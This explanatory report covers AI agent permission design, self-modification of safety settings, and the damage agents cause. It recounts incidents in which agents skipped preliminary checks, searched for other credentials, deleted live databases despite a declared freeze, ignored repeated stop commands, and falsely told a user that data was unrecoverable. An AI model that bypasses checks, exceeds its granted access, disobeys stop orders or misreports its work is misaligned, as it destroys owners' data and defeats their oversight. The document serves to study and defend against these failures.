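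An agent that lacks a permission could ask for it instead of failing. One question for every four or five tasks is a much lighter burden than a prompt for every action. How often the agent asks depends heavily on its design and on the user's habits. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user. The simulated users were programs, so the simulation didn't test whether people would tire of the questions.

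People may also respond to a narrow permission by approving a very broad one. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A token for that one project would be safer, but the next task might be to repair some code, and the one after that might be in another project. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa expect users to approve broad access so that they can get on with their work.

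One proposal is for agents to borrow permissions instead of keeping them. The agent would start with a few permissions and could borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum the owner sets. Each loan would use part of a budget, with more powerful permissions using more of it, and would end automatically. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, but automatic expiry addresses a weakness in permission prompts. A permission the florist approves in a hurry on Friday would be gone by Monday. MiniScope offers a simpler version, in which the user can grant a permission for one session, but it also offers "Always allow".

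Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should measure wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents, and note that the field has no agreed way to do this. Without those measurements, a system can look safer simply because it denies more requests.

### Evidence from invented tasks

Nearly all these results come from tasks invented by researchers or language models. A language model wrote MiniScope's requests, Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote their 20 tasks by hand, and AgentDojo is a simulation. Zhu and colleagues explain that companies publish few records of what people ask their agents to do, and that using them would raise privacy problems. The main real-world materials in these studies are the published permission tables, the connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, and the skills from public marketplaces, even where the tasks used to test them are invented.

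Invented requests probably make the methods look better than they are. A language model asked to invent an office request tends to write a complete sentence with a clear purpose, while a busy shop owner may write four words and assume the rest is obvious. Noyan's classifier was also tested on the same six departments it was trained on, so it may partly have memorised what each department usually needs. Noyan suggests leaving one department out of the training to test this.

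None of these studies compared novices with experts, so they can't show how far computed permissions narrow the competence gap. They should narrow it, because the florist no longer has to understand a list of permissions, but an expert is probably more likely to word a task precisely and to notice when a request for extra access makes no sense. A trial could settle much of this by giving both groups the same agent to use with their own mail and calendars for a few weeks. It would record the over-grants, the failed tasks and how many people in each group had turned the restrictions off by the end.

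## When an agent should refuse to weaken its own protections

In ordinary software, a person has to switch off a restriction, but an agent can edit files and run commands, so it can often change its own settings and turn off the restriction without a person's help.

An agent might weaken its own protections because a restriction interferes with its task, because a web page or email contains instructions to do so, or because the deployer asks. In the first two cases, nobody with authority wanted the change, and the agent should refuse. The deployer's request is harder to judge. The florist is entitled to reconfigure her assistant, but she may know only the result she wants, such as a phone that connects, and not what else the change will do.

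John Hughes of Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow planted instructions or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen the last of these in practice when he wrote in March 2026. He doesn't list the owner's request, because auto mode usually treats a specific request as permission.

### Agents that remove obstacles

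In one example that Hughes adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent that couldn't log in to a service searched the computer's configuration files for other credentials. Hughes finds such behaviour hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving taken too far.

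An agent can also weaken security by granting too much access. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Anthropic reports that auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the change.

The wording of the request made this mistake easier to catch. "Read-only" and "billing" both set limits, much like the scope statements that Yang and colleagues added to their tasks. If the person had asked only for access to the account, the reviewer would have had little to compare the role with. The person might not have noticed that the administrator role was too broad, because it would also have shown the bills.

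Changes to an agent's own approval settings are especially serious because they affect everything it does afterwards. In August 2025 Microsoft published a security record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), for a flaw that let its coding assistant change the setting that controlled whether its actions needed approval. Anyone who gained influence over the agent could therefore take away the user's chance to refuse.

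According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft's August update stops agents from changing security-related configuration files without the user's explicit approval. This closes the loophole, but a tired user can still approve a change when prompted.

### Locks that don't depend on judgment

A product can block an agent from weakening its own protections in two ways, and Claude Code uses both. A language model can reject a change it classifies as unsafe, or ordinary code can prevent the agent from changing the setting.

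Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, so instructions to the model can affect what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can change the permission mode through a menu, a keyboard shortcut or a setting, but not by asking Claude in the chat. Bypass mode, which turns off nearly all checks, is available only if the user enabled it before the session started.

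Files in a project folder can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode either. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* adds that the reviewer ignores reviewer rules in a project's settings files, because a project downloaded from a stranger could otherwise include its own exceptions. Earlier versions did read one of these files.

These locks work the same way no matter who requests the change. The program doesn't have to work out whether an instruction came from the owner or from an email, and no argument can change the result. However, the code covers only the routes its developers thought of. An agent that controls a terminal could try to press the keys that operate Claude Code's own menus. Auto mode has a rule against this, but the reviewer model enforces it, so the lock partly depends on a model's judgment.

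Claude Code protects its settings files more flexibly. A user can't write a rule that approves changes to them in advance, but the mode determines what happens when a change is attempted.

| Mode | What happens when the agent tries to edit its own settings |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user, who can also allow such edits for the rest of the session |
| Auto | The automated reviewer decides |
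| Don't ask (only actions approved in advance can run) | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass | The edit goes ahead |

### Overruling the user's own rules

Auto mode also sets aside some rules that users wrote. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. In its breakdown, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has practically the same effect. If these rules stayed in force, the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.

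Claude Code therefore ignores the broad rules while auto mode is on, but keeps narrow ones. It doesn't change the user's settings file, and the broad rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Similarly, when OpenClaw runs OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw's auto mode replaces unsafe combinations of settings, such as never asking for approval while also removing the sandbox.

This method requires the developers to recognise every rule that is too broad, and Hughes admits that any list of them will be incomplete. For a time, auto mode ignored broad rules for other tools that can run commands but still applied the rules for a tool called Monitor, which can run commands in the same way. A narrow rule can also allow a harmful variant of a command that the user never considered. Cautious users can make auto mode ignore all their rules for shell commands, but this makes the agent slower.

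The reviewer applies two kinds of prohibition to the actions it sees. A specific request from the user overrides a soft denial, such as the one on overwriting a project's shared history, but a hard denial applies whatever the user says. Anthropic describes only one built-in hard denial, which covers sending code, passwords or other sensitive data to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

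The user can remove even a hard denial from the reviewer's rules. Attempts to bypass auto mode come under the soft denials, so an owner who asks for that precisely enough can presumably get it. This makes sense if the owner understands the request, but a precise request often doesn't show that. An expert might say "I need to reach this from my phone" and leave the method open. A novice who understands less might make a more specific request, such as "open a public tunnel and turn off the password", because she copied it from a forum.

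### OpenClaw's dangerous settings

OpenClaw warns owners about some risky settings by starting their names with "dangerously". Its documentation listed 16 of these in October 2026. Nine concern chat apps, and most of those let the assistant recognise people by name, which is presumably risky because names are easy to copy. Three others weaken the sandbox.

Names like `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth` help people who read configuration files, but E2B's guide turned that setting on for its readers. The guide also gives the commands for turning protection back on "after initial testing", but readers whose assistant already works have little reason to go back for them.

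OpenClaw's security audit includes a check for dangerous settings, but the project lists only six conditions that the check tracks, and only one of them is among the 16 settings with the warning in their names. Other parts of the audit may catch some of the remaining 15. The audit also reports when someone has set it to hide findings, so an owner who inherits an installation with few or no warnings can find out why.

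Like `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth`, the switch `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` no longer does anything, but the reason is less reassuring. According to OpenClaw, the program doesn't run its own check for dangerous code when someone installs a plugin, so the switch has none to skip.

OpenClaw has also changed which of its own settings the agent can edit. In July 2026 the agent's settings tool accepted changes to only a few settings, such as how much the model reasons and whether it replies in a group chat only when someone mentions it. The tool rejected all other changes, including changes to whether commands need approval. This follows the fail-safe principle of Saltzer and Schroeder, because the agent can't change any setting the developers add later until they allow it.

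By September, that tool could only read settings, and the agent had to request changes through a separate setup tool, according to OpenClaw's *Run the Gateway*. OpenClaw translates each request into one of a fixed set of operations and checks the agent's authority again before carrying it out. An agent with restricted permissions needs a person's approval, but one with full access, the default, can make permitted changes without it. How much this weakens protection depends on which changes are permitted.

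Neither version fully prevents the agent from weakening its own protections. OpenClaw keeps its settings in a file on the owner's disk, and an agent that can run commands without approval can presumably edit that file directly. OpenClaw's makers treat anyone who can change the file as a trusted operator, which in practice may include the agent.

### "Make my assistant reachable from my phone"

The florist specified a goal but not a method. If the agent's first idea is to expose the gateway to the internet without a password, a product could respond in several ways.

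| Response | What happens | What the florist must still get right |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | The agent explains the danger and declines | She must not reword the request until the agent agrees |
| Code refuses | The gateway won't start on a network without a password | She must set a password and not look for a way around the refusal |
| Warning | The agent describes the risk and continues if she agrees | She must judge the risk |
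| Delay | The connection opens a day later, after a reminder | She must reconsider in time |
| Expiry | The connection opens now and closes after an hour | She must hope that nobody finds it first |
| Safer route | The agent connects the phone over a private network | She must install an app and sign in on both devices |

A model's refusal is the most flexible response because the model can explain it and suggest an alternative, but it is also the least predictable. OpenClaw calls safety instructions to a model "soft guidance" and leaves firm enforcement to tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxes.

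Claude Code's reviewer has standard rules against opening a tunnel that makes a program on the user's computer reachable from the public internet and against running commands that disable a safety check. Both are probably soft denials, since the only built-in hard denial covers sensitive data. They would protect the florist if Claude chose to open the tunnel itself, but might not if she asked for it with a request copied from a forum.

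Warnings leave the florist to make the judgment she is least able to make. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* advises owners to expose the gateway only after they can explain who can reach it, how those people prove who they are, which agents they can start and which tools those agents can use. That is good advice for a specialist, but the florist could probably explain only who can reach the gateway, and she might get that wrong.

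The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Anthropic's program shows a warning that asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does. It saves their answer and doesn't ask again. This avoids approval fatigue, but a person who agreed in a hurry won't see the warning again when the stakes are higher.

A day's delay would give the florist time to change her mind or notice a change she never asked for. Yan proposes a similar countdown that lasts only a few seconds. But a florist who has to wait a day and needs to answer a customer this afternoon will probably look for a faster method, and she may not learn anything overnight that helps her judge the risk.

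An automatic time limit works better for permissions than for unprotected gateways. A user who lets Claude edit its own settings for one session doesn't have to remember to withdraw that permission. But the unprotected decoy gateway that Cruz describes attracted attackers within minutes, so an hour would be long enough for one to get into a user's mailbox. When the gateway stops, OpenClaw closes the connections it opened through Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices in a private network. That helps someone who is testing the program for an evening, but the florist wants her gateway to run all day.

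Tailscale is a safer way to give her what she asked for. The gateway can keep accepting only local connections while her phone reaches it through Tailscale's private network. OpenClaw's runbook recommends this setup for personal use, and recommends that owners choose the narrowest arrangement that works. She may not need Tailscale, because she can already send OpenClaw instructions through a chat app.

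Tailscale can also publish the control panel to the whole internet, but OpenClaw won't start with that option unless the gateway uses a password. If the owner has set the gateway to listen on the private network and that network is down, OpenClaw accepts only connections from the same machine, which keeps the florist safe but leaves her disconnected. The documentation suggests restarting Tailscale or choosing another setting, but one of the settings it lists opens the gateway to the local network. An agent helping her should restart Tailscale.

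Phone access can also be more limited. Anthropic lets people control a Claude Code session on their own computer from a phone, but they can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode from the phone. However, if someone switches to bypass mode at the computer, the phone's menu doesn't show it.

### Settings that the owner never sees

So far the florist has known that she was changing something. When an agent builds software for a person who can't program, she may never learn that a setting exists. Suppose the florist asks a coding agent for a web page where customers can place orders. The page fails with a permission error, and the agent fixes it by letting anyone read the customer database. The page now works, and she can't object to the change because she doesn't know about it.

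Auto mode partly addresses this problem by blocking the agent from disabling tests that check logins or access controls, and from committing a change (saving it to the project's history) that would expose more when the software goes live. But edits inside the project normally skip the reviewer, so the weakened database rule may not be reviewed until the agent commits it. If a novice publishes the page without committing the change, the rule may never be reviewed.

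Existing miss rates are weak evidence of how often agents would create or accept such settings. The requests in AmPermBench don't involve switching off authentication, and the reviewers mostly failed on them because the user had left limits unstated. But if the florist explicitly asks an agent to turn off the login, even a reviewer that interprets requests perfectly would approve the dangerous change.

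A direct test would present the same need to the agent both as a goal ("my customers can't load the page") and as an instruction ("turn off the login"). It would record whether the agent complied, warned the user or found a safer solution. Someone would also have to inspect the finished software, because a novice can be satisfied with software that isn't secure.

### Should a product overrule its owner?

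One argument for obeying the owner is that she knows things the maker doesn't. For example, a gateway without a password may be harmless on a test machine that nobody else can reach. The maker can build exceptions for some of these cases into a refusal. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in bypass mode with full administrator powers unless it is inside a sandbox it recognises.

Refusals also drive people to workarounds, which may be worse than the original request, as with some OpenClaw owners' reverse proxies. People are more likely to resort to workarounds if they don't understand the refusal. In most sessions, the only reason Anthropic's reviewer gives is "Blocked by classifier". An experienced developer can often work out what went wrong, but the florist would learn only that something had been blocked. Blocks aren't rare. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto,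 which uses auto mode, include at least one.

Another objection to broad refusals is that the computer belongs to the owner. If the agent's maker can overrule her for her own safety, it can also do so for its own convenience. Such refusals would give a few companies a great deal of control over what people do with their own machines.

However, the florist can't accept a risk on her customers' behalf, and even her consent for herself is weaker if she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. If she types a command that publishes her mailbox, thinking that it connects a phone, she hasn't really chosen to publish it.

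An agent has the strongest case for refusing when the harm would fall on other people and the owner can get what she wants another way. A public gateway without a password meets both conditions, since she can set a password in a few minutes and still connect from her phone. If she wants the agent to delete old drafts without asking, a clear warning is enough, because the drafts are hers and no other setting would spare her the confirmation prompts.

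Some protections cause so little inconvenience that an agent should keep them even after the owner has turned off everything else. In bypass mode, Claude Code still asks for confirmation before it runs the standard command to delete the user's home folder. The confirmation takes a few seconds for someone who wants to delete the folder, and it protects everyone else from a mistake by the model.

For other dangerous actions, hard denials are a compromise that stops the agent but not the owner. This works well against an overeager agent or a hostile email, because neither can leave auto mode on the owner's behalf. It does less to protect the florist from her own misunderstanding, since she can paste a command from a forum as easily as she can type a request. OpenClaw's gateway also covers that case, because it won't start unprotected no matter who typed the command.

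## Replit's deleted database: limiting and undoing an agent's damage

A design can also limit what the deployer loses when a harmful action gets past every check. The loss depends on what the agent could reach and whether anyone can undo what it did. Replit, a service where people build and publish apps by describing them to an agent, changed both after its agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025.

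### A freeze that existed only in words

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. By SaaStr's account, he had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with the agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. heise's *Artificial intelligence* adds that a file of standing instructions required the agent to show him every proposed change and get explicit permission before making it.

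When the database appeared empty, the agent ran a command that wiped it, deleting 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The freeze did not stop the agent because it was only text for the model to read. Nothing in Replit's system checked the agent's commands against it, and SaaStr says it was impossible to enforce a real freeze on the platform. The agent also had full access to the live data because Replit used the same database for testing and the published app, which Lemkin had never imagined.

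The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it anyway. SaaStr blames the false answer on the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin nearly missed this function because he relied on the agent to tell him about it.

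Many reports quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible answer whether or not it is accurate. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", though Lemkin had been building the app for only nine days. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called the deletion "unacceptable".

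### What Replit changed

Masad announced separate databases for testing and live use, better rollback and a mode for planning without making changes. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. If the agent changes the structure of the test database, for example by removing a column, the change reaches the live one only when the owner publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner try the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval.

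This protects live data even if the agent ignores or forgets an instruction, and the owner doesn't have to know that two databases exist. She does have to answer some questions when she publishes the app. If she renames a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the data in it. The protection covers only the live database that Replit manages. If the app instead uses an outside database, through connection details stored in the project, the agent may be able to change that database.

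Some owners dislike the separation. In a Replit forum thread titled *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one asked how to restore the old arrangement, and another suggested pointing the live app at the test database. Doing that gives the agent access to live data again.

Replit offers several ways to restore data. The agent saves checkpoints as it works, and rolling back to one restores the code, the test database and the agent's memory, but never the live database. For live data, Replit keeps a continuous history by default, which lets the owner return the database to any second of the past seven days. She can't go forward again after restoring, so choosing too early a time loses the newest orders. She can also shorten the history or turn it off to reduce storage costs. Some paid plans also offer separate daily backups, but she has to switch them on.

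Replit (2025) introduced the planning mode that September. One page of its documentation describes a switch that lets the agent plan without modifying code or data until the user approves. According to another page, planning now works "without a separate mode", and users who don't want the agent to start building should say so explicitly. Without the switch, users would again depend on the agent following an instruction, as Lemkin did.

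### A safety researcher's inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to the person who deployed it, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, so few deployers could have understood the danger better.

She had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its conversation into a summary. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

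Willison reproduces her messages to the agent. At 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and, at 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails and that she had to intervene physically to stop it.

Yue had taken precautions that most owners wouldn't think of. She tested the agent on a small inbox and removed every instruction she could find that told it to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. But the small inbox never triggered compaction, so her test couldn't reveal the problem. She used her expertise to word and test an instruction, but left the agent with permission to delete. If it had been able to read mail but not delete it, it couldn't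 have gone against her wish, however much of the conversation it lost.

### PocketOS: a token that could delete everything

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and sent one request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

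PocketOS had separate test and live environments, but the token worked in both. Crane had created it to manage web domains and says he had no warning that it could also delete data. He also says Railway offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that it did offer them, but concedes that the setup process didn't make clear which token to choose and that the easiest route gave the most access.

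Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But deletion requests that a program sent directly to Railway took effect immediately, and the agent sent its request that way.

The volume's backups also seemed to be gone, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

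Railway did recover the data, as Tom's Hardware confirmed in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. It keeps disaster copies at another site for every customer, regardless of their backup settings. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and delayed the deletion of backups as well. These changes protect customers who have never thought about what a token can do. The rental firms would still have faced disruption that Saturday unless someone had quickly found how to undo the deletion.

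Other victims may be less lucky. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a report that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent had access to the production server and that the show can't air.

### Amazon's Kiro: an agent error or a user error?

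In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud service was interrupted while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, attributed the interruption to the agent in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. It reportedly lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

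Amazon rejected this account and blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event prompted no customer inquiries and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim of a second event entirely false.

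The two explanations of the December event are compatible, because an agent can choose a harmful action and a role that is too broad can let it succeed. Amazon sells the agent, so it has an interest in blaming the role, but it is right that the same role would have let a person or an ordinary script do the same damage. Its explanation also implies that an engineer at one of the world's largest cloud companies had more access than expected. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which a florist working alone can't do.

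### How the protections work

The main methods of limiting damage act at different moments, from before a command runs to long after it has finished.

A sandbox works before and during the command. The operating system blocks any attempt to reach files or network addresses outside the sandbox. The agent can still damage anything inside it, so a sandbox around the florist's order folder protects her family photographs but not her orders.

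The host can create a separate copy of the database or app for testing and give the agent credentials only for that copy. The agent can experiment and break things there, and the owner publishes the result once it works. This separation fails if the agent finds credentials for the live system, as happened at PocketOS. Limiting each credential to one task reduces this danger.

With staging, the system records the agent's proposed changes, lists them for the owner, and applies them only after approval. In May 2026 a Railway customer, danniel-porto, reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had erased his data. Railway's support bot replied that his screenshots showed the volume's removal marked "Discarded", so it had never taken effect. He had no backup, so staging may have been the only thing that saved his data.

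Delayed deletion gives people time to recover data after they approve its deletion. The system marks the data as deleted and takes it out of use, but erases it only when a waiting period ends. Railway waits 48 hours, and Replit waits seven days when someone removes a whole live database. A florist whose data was deleted at closing time on Friday evening would return on Monday morning too late to recover it from Railway.

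The delay also covers only some kinds of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer had deleted the contents of a database, but not the volume that held it, and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply called these "two very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguards were for deleted volumes, though both look like an empty database to the owner.

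The last resort is a backup, which a separate system makes on a schedule and stores where the agent's credentials don't work. If the same credentials can delete both the data and the backups, one mistake can destroy both. Railway's command-line tool can delete backups and has an option to skip the confirmation, so an agent with a powerful enough token might remove them. According to Railway's *Backups* page, customers have to create backups by hand or set a schedule, apart from the disaster copies that Railway keeps for itself.

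| Protection | What the deployer must still do |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Turn it on if the maker ships it off, and choose the folders and sites the agent needs |
| Separate test copy | Keep passwords and tokens for the live system out of every file the agent can read |
| Staged changes | Read the list and recognise a harmful change before approving it |
| Delayed deletion | Notice the loss and cancel the deletion before the period ends |
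| Backups out of reach | Switch them on, keep them under a separate account, and check that restoring works |

A host can take over much of this work. Replit automatically creates the live database and starts its seven-day history, and Railway's delay applies to everyone. The owner still has to read the list of changes and notice any loss, and both require her to know what her data should look like.

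### What 290 reports of damaged files show

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied how such damage happens on people's own computers. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about 13 agent products, mostly coding tools. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

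The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its work.

Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwritten or altered files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. When the agent's reaction was clear from the report, the agent continued as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases. When the outcome of recovery was known, 31% of victims could restore everything easily, 29% needed considerable effort, and 40% lost some or all of the data permanently.

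User approval played a part in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the agent did ask, but the prompt didn't show what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even an expert who reads every prompt can approve a destructive action.

People who had trouble are more likely to write about it, as with the Reddit posts about OpenClaw, so the 80 cases show that this kind of accident happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

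Weak protections in the products contributed to 218 reports, more than the models' mistakes (168) or user approval did. In 77 of those 218 reports, a restriction covered the agent's built-in tools but not ordinary commands that do the same thing. For example, an agent that couldn't delete a file with its built-in delete tool could still delete it with an operating system command.

Sandboxes were often off or easy to leave. Of six major coding tools that Zhong and colleagues examined, three shipped with the sandbox off, one had none, and two had it on but offered to rerun a failed command outside it. Sandboxes also blocked legitimate work such as building and testing software, and repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off. Users also disabled other restrictions that got in the way of their work. One Cursor user turned off protection against deletion so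 that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### A filesystem that can undo the agent's work

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that combines staging with undo. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs its commands on what looks like the normal disk. YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the original files alone.
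2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
3. If a command tries to open a file that needs permission, such as a security key outside the project, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command secretly did damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted the code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the harm in only one task, by examining the program and asking the user first. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal. In one of these, a script copied a project's source files to a new folder and then deleted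 the originals, which Claude Code took for an ordinary part of releasing software. The original files were still safe because YoloFS had not yet applied the changes.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced how often it needed the user from 0.9 times per task to 0.4. Codex did about as well without YoloFS, succeeding 100% of the time and also needing the user 0.4 times per task.

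The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. A script also stood in for the user and approved every request, so the tests don't show whether people would catch the three cases that the agent missed. A novice would find those the hardest to catch, since the damage resembled a normal part of the job. A novice might also not know how to answer a YoloFS prompt about whether a program may read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, a file that holds a private key.

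YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer. It couldn't have restored Lemkin's database or Yue's mail, which the agents changed on other companies' servers. At PocketOS, it might have asked the user for permission before the agent read the token, but only if the file was outside the project folder. Once the request had gone to Railway, only Railway could reverse it.

### What nobody can undo

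A backup can restore a deleted file intact, but it can't make leaked information secret again. The florist can change a stolen password so that the old one no longer works, but she can't change her customers' home addresses. If her assistant sends a customer the wrong price, she can apologise but can't make the customer forget it. Whether she can recover a mistaken payment depends on her bank and the recipient.

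YoloFS lets the agent change project files without asking, because the user can reverse those changes later, but it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Reserving prompts for actions that can't be undone would spare people many pointless decisions and perhaps some approval fatigue.

A personal assistant could follow the same rule by sorting and archiving mail freely but holding each outgoing message or payment until the owner approves it. But writing to customers is much of what the florist wants her assistant to do. If it sends 40 replies a day, having to approve each one would bring back approval fatigue. A countdown like the one Yan proposes would let her cancel a message, but only if she noticed it in time. A limit on messages per hour or spending per week would keep a runaway agent from writing to every customer or emptying the account, but it wouldn't stop a single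 reply that gives away someone's address.

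## Laws that require safe default settings

Replit and Railway made their products safer only after an agent had destroyed a customer's data, and no law required them to. A law can require safe defaults before the first accident. It also moves the duty to choose safe settings from the deployer to the maker, who can set the default once for every customer.

### Britain's ban on shared passwords

In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai spread through internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It searched for these devices and tried to log in with about 60 combinations of factory username and password, which makers had reused across whole product lines. Its operators took over hundreds of thousands of devices and used them to flood other computers with traffic. On 21 October they attacked Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, and many Americans couldn't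 reach sites such as Twitter and Netflix for hours.

Advice to choose a better password would have done little. Many owners didn't know their camera had a password, and on some models they had no way to change it. An infected camera also kept working, so its owner had no reason to look for a problem that mainly hurt other people.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act bans universal default passwords. Since 29 April 2024, each connected device sold to consumers must either have its own password or make the buyer set one. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

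An inspector can check the password rule by buying two cameras and comparing their passwords. As with web certificates, nearly everyone wants the same outcome and anyone can test for it. The rule's effect on attacks is much harder to establish. As with MongoDB, the new default doesn't change devices already in use, and later versions of Mirai also exploit software flaws, which a unique password doesn't fix.

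The British law covers devices rather than programs that people download, so it doesn't apply to an agent like OpenClaw.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software as well as devices. Makers must supply each product "with a secure by default configuration" and let the user reset it to its original state. A florist who changed settings on a forum's advice could then restore the safe ones without knowing which she had changed.

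The rule's one explicit exception lets a maker and a business customer agree on something else for a tailor-made product. The florist runs a business, but she buys the same assistant as everyone else, so its maker couldn't use this exception. More broadly, the requirement applies only "where applicable", based on the maker's own risk assessment, and a maker who decides that it doesn't apply has to justify this in the product's technical documentation.

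Several other requirements address problems that agents have already had. The product must control who can access it, expose as little as possible to attackers and limit the damage from an incident. Where applicable, it must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. The maker must handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.

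The Act also makes it harder for a maker to blame the user. The risk assessment must cover "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes uses the maker didn't intend but that are likely to result from ordinary human behaviour. After the exposures of early 2026, the maker of a personal agent would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee owners opening the agent to the internet to reach it from a phone. On this reading, a closed default may not be enough, and the maker should also provide a safe way to connect. Courts don't have to accept this reading, because the Act requires products to be secure only if people install and maintain them properly, and a maker could argue that the florist didn't.

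### Dates and penalties

The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, and the 2026 changes did not change that date. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident, within 24 hours of learning of it. They must also inform affected users. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance with 67 practical examples. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding.

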